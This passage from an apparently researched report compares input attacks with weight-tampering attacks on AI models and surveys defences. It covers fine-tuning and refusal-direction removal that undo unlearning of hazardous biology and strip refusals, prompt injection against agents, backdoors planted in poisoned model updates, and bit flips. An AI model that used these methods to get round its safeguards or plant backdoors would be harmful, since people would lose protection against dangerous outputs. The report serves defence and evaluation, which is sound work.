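The best direct comparison of input and parameter attacks measures how much each can elicit from one model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) modified the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove hazardous biology knowledge without harming other abilities. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

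They then tried to recover the knowledge with five input attacks, including greedy coordinate gradient and a handwritten prompt, and six tampering attacks. Four of the tampering attacks changed the weights through fine-tuning or pruning, and the other two changed the model's internal numbers while it ran. They measured the result with a multiple-choice test, on which the original model scored 0.70 and guessing would score about 0.25.

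The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 0.26. The best input attack raised it only to 0.28, but the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66, nearly the original level. Across the best versions of all eight methods, input attacks raised the score by 0.01 to 0.14, and tampering attacks raised it by 0.08 to 0.47. The method that limited the gain from tampering to 0.08 also badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

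Most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and such a step can hardly teach a model hazardous biology. Fine-tuning also took less computation than greedy coordinate gradient, which needed at least 5,120 forward passes through the model. Che and colleagues count between 1 and 16 for fine-tuning, although their listed settings include some runs of 50 steps.

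The comparison somewhat disadvantages input attacks, because each was limited to a single piece of text that had to work for any question. A prompt written for a particular question might recover more.

### Why fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate

A developer can't test a model against prompts that nobody has invented yet, so Che and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning could serve as a substitute test. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private input attack, which most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

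Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative estimate, one that usually overstates what an input could recover. An input can only use what the fixed weights θ already compute, whereas fine-tuning can change the computation and bring out knowledge that no known prompt reaches. The estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because one attacker searches over inputs x and the other over weights θ, and neither search contains the other. This is why a few models were exceptions. All 65 models also came from the same 8-billion-parameter original, so the pattern may be weaker in other models.

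We can learn little about reach from these results. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model changes only their own copy, so the 0.66 they get from it doesn't affect the copy on a company's server or a stranger's phone. A prompt that gained only 0.02 could still be sent to all of those copies. An attacker who wants hazardous knowledge needs just one working copy, so the experiment didn't count how many other devices an attack would affect. Of the factors in the reach formula, Che and colleagues measured only whether an attack succeeds once it reaches the model.

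### Other comparisons of strength

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that many open models are vulnerable to tampering. It tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open models, with 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. A standard scorer rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. On every model, the most effective attack scored above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

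The harmful attacks that changed weights averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. An attack that changed only the internal numbers at run time was comparatively mild on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These results fit the pattern Che and colleagues found, but Hossain and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts, so their benchmark can't directly compare attacks on inputs with attacks on weights.

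They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that adapts an open model for its own product may therefore weaken the refusals of every copy it sells, with no attacker involved. Ordinary jailbreaks would then probably work better on all its customers' devices.

A newer comparison looks even more lopsided at first. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested language models that developers had hardened against harmful fine-tuning. Their input attack supplied the opening words of the model's reply, so that the reply began by agreeing. Their parameter attack removed the refusal direction, described earlier, from the weights. On one hardened 8-billion-parameter model, a standard set of harmful requests succeeded 1% of the time without an attack, 10% with the supplied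 opening and 93% with the edited weights.

Part of that gap comes from the number of attempts. Kuo and colleagues used a single fixed opening, but they tried 96 versions of the weight edit and counted a success if any of them worked. With one version, chosen in advance on separate requests, the success rate fell from 93% to 8%. On two other sets of requests, a single chosen version still succeeded 58% and 84% of the time. Editing weights is therefore probably stronger, but by a less predictable margin than the headline figures suggest.

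### A fleet of 100,000 cameras

These experiments don't measure reach, so an invented example is more useful for comparing it. Suppose a company runs the same model in 100,000 vehicle cameras, and 2% of them pass a certain road sign. An attacker who alters the sign reaches 2,000 cameras. If the altered sign fools the model 20% of the time, it affects 400 of them.

Another attacker slips a backdoor into an official update and uses a sticker on the same sign to trigger it. If the trigger works 90% of the time, it affects 1,800 cameras, and the backdoor stays until the company replaces the model. A third attacker flips bits in one camera's memory and affects only that camera.

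Let N be the number of cameras, m the share that pass the sign, u the share that install the poisoned update, p the success rate of the doctored sign and t that of the trigger. Then

input attack = N · m · p,  poisoned update = N · u · m · t

Both expressions contain N and m, so a busier road helps both attackers equally. The poisoned update reaches more cameras only if u · t exceeds p. With the numbers above, u must be above 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

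| Assumption | Doctored sign | Poisoned update | Bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 400 | 1,800 | 1 |
| Only 15% of cameras install the update | 400 | 270 | 1 |
| The doctored sign works 95% of the time | 1,900 | 1,800 | 1 |
| The trigger is an object that every camera sees | 400 | 90,000 | 1 |
| One server runs the model for 5,000 cameras, and the flip wrecks it | 400 | 1,800 | 5,000 |
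| The company installs a clean, retrained model | About 156 | 0 | 0 |

The same threshold applies to the attacker's chance of getting the backdoor into the update. If that chance is 10%, the poisoned update affects 180 cameras on average, fewer than the doctored sign. But each attempt has a 90% chance of affecting no cameras and a 10% chance of affecting 1,800. An attacker who wants to be certain of a few victims would choose the sign, while one willing to risk failure might prefer the update.

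A trigger that occurs without the attacker supplying it, like the company name in Hu and colleagues' file paths, makes the largest difference to reach. But it gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates, and a backdoor that makes 90,000 cameras malfunction won't stay secret for long.

The reach of a bit flip depends on where the model runs. A flip that wrecks a shared server needs no trigger and affects more cameras than the poisoned update once the server handles more than 1,800. A flip that plants a backdoor on the same server would affect only 90 of its 5,000 cameras, assuming that 2% of them pass the sign and the attack succeeds on 90% of those.

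The last row reverses the original order. Loading a clean model removes both the backdoor and the bit flip, but the doctored sign may still fool the new model because input attacks transfer. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Google's file classifier, the success rate of one attack fell from about 90% to 35%. If the sign lost the same proportion of its effect, it would still fool about 156 of the 2,000 cameras. If a company retrained its model on the same poisoned data, the backdoor would remain.

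### Where the two kinds of attack overlap

The 2% limit applies to the poisoned update as well as the doctored sign, because a backdoor's trigger is an input. Changing the parameters makes the model easier to fool, but someone still has to put the sticker where the cameras will see it clearly. Only parameter attacks that work without a trigger, such as wrecking the model or giving it a general preference, avoid this step.

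Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treat the two attacks as ends of one scale. In their account, a trigger is a universal perturbation, and poisoning the model makes that perturbation work better. An attacker who changes only the input has to change it more, which makes it look less like the original. One who changes only the model risks altering its answers to other inputs, which a tester might notice. An attacker who can do both looks for an input x′ and weights θ′ that minimise

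J(θ′, x′, t) + λ · (change to the input) + ν · (change to other answers)

As before, J is the error, measured here against the attacker's chosen label t. The factors λ (lambda) and ν (nu) represent how much the attacker cares about each kind of exposure.

The three-number classifier shows how two changes can succeed together when neither would alone. Its weights are (2, −1, 1), and it gives the input (1, 1, 0.5) a score of 1.5, which is a yes. Changing the second weight to −1.75 lowers the score to 0.75, still a yes. Moving each coordinate of the input by 0.2, with the original weights, lowers it to 0.7, also a yes. Making both changes lowers it to 0.75 − 0.2 × 4.75 = −0.2, which is a no. The combined drop is slightly larger than the sum of the two separate drops because the change to the second coordinate is now multiplied by 1.75 instead of 1.

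Pang and colleagues found a much stronger version of this in neural networks. On photographs of skin lesions, an input attack limited to a fifth of the change it would have needed alone raised the probability of the attacker's label to about 25%. Poisoning reached about 40% when limited to a fifth of its usual side effects. Together, the two exceeded 80%. The attacker in these tests controlled both the model and the input, which is hard to achieve in practice, but anyone planting a backdoor already plans to use both.

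The overlap also makes it hard to tell how much a backdoor adds. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes small patches that act like triggers in models nobody has poisoned. The trigger that Roy and colleagues used for their bit-flip backdoor also fooled unaltered models about half the time. If the sticker in the camera example did the same, it would fool 1,000 cameras running the clean model, and the poisoned update would account for only 800 of the 1,800.

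An input attack can also make a parameter attack possible. For example, hidden instructions that get a coding agent to install a program could give an attacker the access needed to flip bits in a model's parameters. A comment on a web page could be both kinds of attack, by misleading the agents that read it and later entering the training data of the models that replace them.

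## What protects many systems that share a weakness?

No defence yet removes a shared weakness, but several can reduce the number of systems that one attack misleads or the harm it does on each. A developer can harden the model, limit what it is allowed to do, give customers copies that differ from one another, or replace a version that attackers have obtained. Protecting the model's weights requires separate tools, which don't help against misleading inputs.

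### Training on attacks

In ordinary training, the algorithm reduces a model's error on each example as it stands. In adversarial training, it reduces the error on the worst nearby version of each example:

minimise over θ:  E[ max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here δ (delta) is the change to the input and E is the average over the training data. At every training step, an attack such as PGD searches for the worst δ, and the algorithm then adjusts θ so that the model gets the altered example right. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to the usual one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that this slowdown has limited the method's use on large datasets. For its own training on ImageNet, the paper used three search steps instead of ten.

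Hardened models also perform worse on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for three of the four groups. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Images | Hardened models | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy lost to hardening (points) |
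|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. For CIFAR-100, the loss shrinks to 14.0 points if only comparisons between identical designs count. The most robust CIFAR-10 model did much better than average, with 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.3% under attack. However, it still failed on about a quarter of the images under attack.

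Whether this is a good bargain depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, hardening costs c points of accuracy on normal images, and the hardened model gets g percent of attacked images right. Hardening then reduces the total number of mistakes only if the share of inputs that are attacks is above

c / (c + g)

With the averages above, that is about 12% for CIFAR-10, 15% for ImageNet and 35% for CIFAR-100. Few systems face that many attacks, so hardening makes sense mainly where one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. Hardened models also tend to share their remaining weaknesses, as the third section described, so all the models in an industry could still fail at once if they were hardened the same way.

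A developer can clean a model's inputs instead of changing the model. *MAPE* (2026) describes a network that removes adversarial patterns from a picture before a classifier sees it. After being trained once, the network protected both a convolutional network and a vision transformer without being retrained for either. This is convenient for a company with many models, but every product that uses the same cleaner shares its weaknesses. Attackers defeated several earlier cleaning methods by including the cleaning step when computing their attacks.

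### Training agents on near-duplicate attacks

Language model developers harden agents against prompt injection in a similar way. They run an automated attacker against the agent, then retrain the agent on the injections that work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks on its other models, partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests.

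A larger collection of attacks doesn't always give better protection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that university researchers ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

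The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three attacks that were new to both copies. The copy trained on the larger collection failed on as many as 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on at most 11.

The likely reason is that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it reuses that trick on one task after another. Both tools check for variety by measuring differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' own measure, both collections stopped adding much that was new early on.

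A gap of eight tasks out of 40 could partly be chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The two collections also differed in more than size, because they came from different tools. The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to repetition. The training did not make the model worse than it had been. The researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken the untrained model on all of them.

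### Limiting what a misled agent can do

The same researchers built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. Against the trained agent, ready-made injections succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on at most four of the 40 difficult tasks.

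The hardened Qwen3-4B remained useful, completing 64.95% of tasks with no attack present, compared with 61.86% for the original. These rates are consistent with 63 and 60 tasks out of 97. Agents hardened by standard methods can learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. The published results don't show how much of PIPETTE's benefit comes from the varied attacks and how much from the check.

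PIPETTE relies on a check the model has learned, so another input might mislead it. A developer can also enforce limits outside the model. For example, the program that carries out an agent's actions could refuse to send money or run commands once the agent has read a stranger's web page. This rule would apply regardless of the injection's wording or which model read it, so transfer between models would not help the attacker.

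In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint said that an assistant that can only summarise pages is a low risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target. In the earlier worked example, a web page misled 720 agents, and 180 of them did something harmful. A rule that blocked nine in ten of those harmful actions would cut the number to 18 without making any agent harder to fool.

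Such a rule also blocks some legitimate work. For example, paying an invoice that arrives by email requires the agent to read a stranger's text and then send money. A limit on actions also does not prevent wrong answers. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, attackers caused wrong answers more often than they caused changes to an application.

Asking the user to confirm each risky action leaves the agent more useful. For a payment, the user has to see the real recipient and amount, taken directly from the pending transaction. The misled agent's description may hide the attack, as it usually did in the successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them.

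A second source of evidence can catch errors that the user would miss. A car could compare a speed limit sign with its map, and an agent could compare a web page with a trusted copy of the real site. In Zscaler's test, the fake DeBank page fooled two leading models only when they had no such copy. If an attack fools one check 20% of the time and an independent check 5% of the time, it fools both 1% of the time. Two cameras running the same model are not independent, because an input that fools one will usually fool the other.

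### A different copy for each customer

Zhang and colleagues, whose doctored road sign illustrated replication in the first section, proposed giving every customer a slightly different model. Retraining for each customer would be slow, so they add a second component to one trained model:

fᵢ(x) = ( f(x) + Rᵢ(x) ) / ‖ f(x) + Rᵢ(x) ‖₁

Here f(x) is the original model's list of scores, one for each class, and Rᵢ(x) is a second list that depends on customer i's secret number. The division makes the combined scores add up to 1.

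In the best version, the secret number generates a set of hidden patterns for each class. The component measures how strongly the picture matches each pattern, and its score rises and falls steeply as the match changes. This adds many small peaks and dips to scores that used to vary smoothly. The original model is usually very sure about an ordinary picture, so the extra scores seldom change its answer. But an attacker searching for a small change that fools the model tends to find one that relies on a nearby dip. Other customers' copies have their dips in different places, so the same change is less likely to fool them.

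A version that uses fewer resources shuffles the model's scores, multiplies them by a constant and adds them to the original scores. This pairs each class with a secret second class, which varies from copy to copy. To lower the score for "stop sign", the attacker has to lower the score of the paired class too.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with 32 × 32 pixel images. They used three attacks that rely only on the model's final label. Among images that fooled the attacker's copy, the replication rate in the table is the percentage that also fooled the victim's copy.

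| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10: Boundary | CIFAR-10: HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10: GeoDA | Signs: Boundary | Signs: HopSkipJump | Signs: GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Shuffled scores | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 12.1 |
| Bumps and holes | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Trained separately, with bumps and holes | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

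The paper's best-known result is the 0.5% for HopSkipJump on traffic signs. For separately trained copies, its abstract gives 6.5% and its results table gives 7.0%. Under GeoDA, bumps and holes did slightly worse than separate training on signs, and the shuffled scores did worse than separate training in five of the six tests.

Bumps and holes lowered accuracy only slightly, from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on signs. Each copy needed only 2 kilobytes of extra storage and 0.4 milliseconds more per image, whereas training a separate copy took about an hour and required 78 megabytes.

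The low rates probably make every method in the table look better than it is, because all three attacks look for the smallest change that works. In the 2013 digit experiments, such changes rarely fooled a second network of the same design until the researchers enlarged them. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who enlarge their changes in this way.

### Why the copies must stay sealed

The scheme assumes that customers can send inputs to their copies and read the answers, but cannot inspect the model's internals. A customer who extracted the weights could remove the added component and attack the original model, which all the copies share. The seller therefore has to keep the model on a server or in tamper-resistant hardware. The scheme also assumes that the attacker can send only a few inputs to the victim's copy.

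Customers who pool their copies can weaken the defence even without removing anything. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, explain why with sets. Let O be the inputs that fool the original model, and Aᵢ the inputs that fool copy i because of its own holes. An input that fools all of n pooled copies belongs to

O ∪ (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ)

Each copy the attackers add shrinks the part in brackets, because fewer holes line up across all their copies. Most of what remains is in O, and those inputs also fool the victim's copy. In tests, the attackers averaged their copies' outputs, which blurred the individual holes, and their success rose linearly with the number of copies.

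The 2023 paper addresses this by varying the strength of the added component, making it strong where the original model is nearly undecided or very sure, and weak in between. With this change, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 pooled copies. Under a different pooled attack, the rate rose more slowly than before, but the researchers could pool at most ten copies and couldn't tell whether it would level off.

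The revised copies were also harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump fooled the attacker's own copy 44.3% of the time, down from 97.5%. The drop may only mean that the design disrupted the attack's search, as intended. Defensive distillation and 8-bit rounding also disrupted direct searches, but attackers got around both by training a surrogate.

The same approach might work here. An attacker could use their own copy to label thousands of pictures, then train a surrogate on the labels. The surrogate would probably learn the broad shape that all the copies share and miss the small holes, so attacks built with it would target O. Zhang and colleagues consider about a million queries feasible for a customer, far more than the 6,400 that Papernot and colleagues needed in 2016. Neither paper on customer copies tested this attack.

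### A few very different models

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, trained between three and eight models together so that attacks on one would not work on the others. During training, they calculated an attack on each model and penalised every other model whose error it raised:

penalty = max( Jᵢ(x + attack on model j) − Jᵢ(x), 0 )

They first tried only turning the models' gradients away from each other. With three models, this left the others just 21% accurate under a transferred PGD attack. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 96.2%. Two models with perpendicular gradients can evidently still share attacks, because their error doesn't change linearly, contrary to what the formula of Demontis and colleagues assumes.

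The set of eight models kept nearly all its accuracy on ordinary inputs, scoring 93.5%, compared with 94.1% for a normal model and 85.2% for an adversarially trained one. Against a 20-step PGD attack built on one of the eight, the others still averaged 89.9% accuracy. Building attacks on several models together was also less dangerous than with rewritten copies. In a set of four, attacks built on three models together reduced those three to 0% accuracy but left the fourth at 96.9%.

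Eight models are too few to give each of 100,000 customers a different one. If the company shared them out evenly, 12,500 customers would have the same model as the attacker. Including the mistakes on the other seven models, an attack would mislead about 21% of customers. An attacker who obtained all eight models could fool everyone. Larger sets are hard to make because the number of pairs that must be trained to differ grows with the square of the number of models, and training all the pairs at once became unstable beyond about five models.

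### Replacing a version that attackers have obtained

A company that runs one model at a time can replace it after a breach. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) made replacements from the same training data by adding artificial images to some classes. Each version learned to recognise a different set of irrelevant patterns, which gave it different weaknesses. They trained 50 candidates, then chose each new version by testing which candidate best resisted attacks built on all the earlier versions.

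On CIFAR-10, an attack built on one version worked on another version 19% of the time on average. The rate was 13% for pictures of skin lesions and 2% for faces. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point.

The protection weakened as attackers collected more versions. Attackers who had all seven earlier CIFAR-10 models fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. A filter that detected inputs built on old versions cut this to 22.5%. The company also has to notice each breach, because replacing models gives no protection while the attacker has the version in use.

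Defenses do worse in later tests that give attackers more resources. In 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, attackers who trained many surrogate models got past most ways of making Google's file classifier differ from its public version. The researchers suspect that the secret-key scrambling Google chose instead works because file types differ so clearly from one another, and they don't know whether it would work on harder tasks. This report cites no published test of this strength for any of the three customer-copy and versioning schemes above, so their low transfer rates are best treated as results against weaker attackers.

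### Checking the weights

A publisher can protect a model file with a digital signature. The publisher's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and each device recalculates the fingerprint before loading the model. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the device can reject an altered file. But this check detects only changes made after signing, so the file will still pass if poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor.

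A signature on the file also can't detect a bit that flips later in memory. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks for such flips by running a fixed test prompt of about 200 tokens through the model and comparing the resulting numbers in the last layer with a stored copy. A changed weight usually affects every layer after it, so even a small change tends to show up in the last one. The method caught more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multi-bit flips, and slowed the models by 1% to 7.7%.

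LM-Fix can also repair the damage. It finds the affected layer, narrows the fault to particular rows and columns of weights, and solves equations to recover the original values. This is over 100 times faster than reloading the model and takes 1.9% to 5% more memory.

Running the test before releasing each answer is safest. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that less frequent tests would also work, because an earlier attack on graphics processors took about 30 hours to find a useful bit flip in each memory bank. That argument is weaker now that GPUThor has produced thousands of times as many flips. A fixed test prompt would also miss a flip in the numbers stored for the opening of another customer's prompt, because the test never uses them.

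Customers of a remote service can't inspect its memory, but *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets them check that the provider ran the promised model. While answering, the server produces a short cryptographic tag that commits it to all the model's internal numbers. The customer then asks for proofs about some of the layers, and a server that has changed the numbers in those layers can't produce valid ones. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the server's running time, and checking took the customer 0.12% of that time without a graphics processor. Because the customer checks only some layers, there is a small chance that tampering goes undetected.

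None of these tools stops an input attack, which changes only the input x in f(x; θ). A signature and a memory check confirm that the weights θ are unchanged, and a proof confirms that the server calculated f correctly. If an altered photograph makes an assistant call a dangerous drug safe, the signature is still valid, the weights still pass the memory check, and the proof correctly shows that the promised model gave that answer.

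### When a fast update helps and when it hurts

A company that finds an input attack in use can update its model fastest when the model runs on its own servers, as at Gmail, where one change protected all users. Phones and cars take longer, and each one stays vulnerable until it installs the update.

The same speed helps an attacker who has slipped a backdoor into the update. Suppose a company with 100,000 cameras sends each new model to 1% of them for a week before releasing it to the rest. If someone discovers a backdoor during that week, it has reached only 1,000 cameras. But if the update was meant to stop a doctored road sign from fooling the cameras, the other 99,000 remain exposed for another week.

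The trial week may also fail to expose the backdoor if none of the first cameras encounters its trigger. The company can shorten the delay by keeping a tested older version ready to restore. Restoring it would remove the backdoor from every camera but would also bring back the weakness the update was meant to fix.
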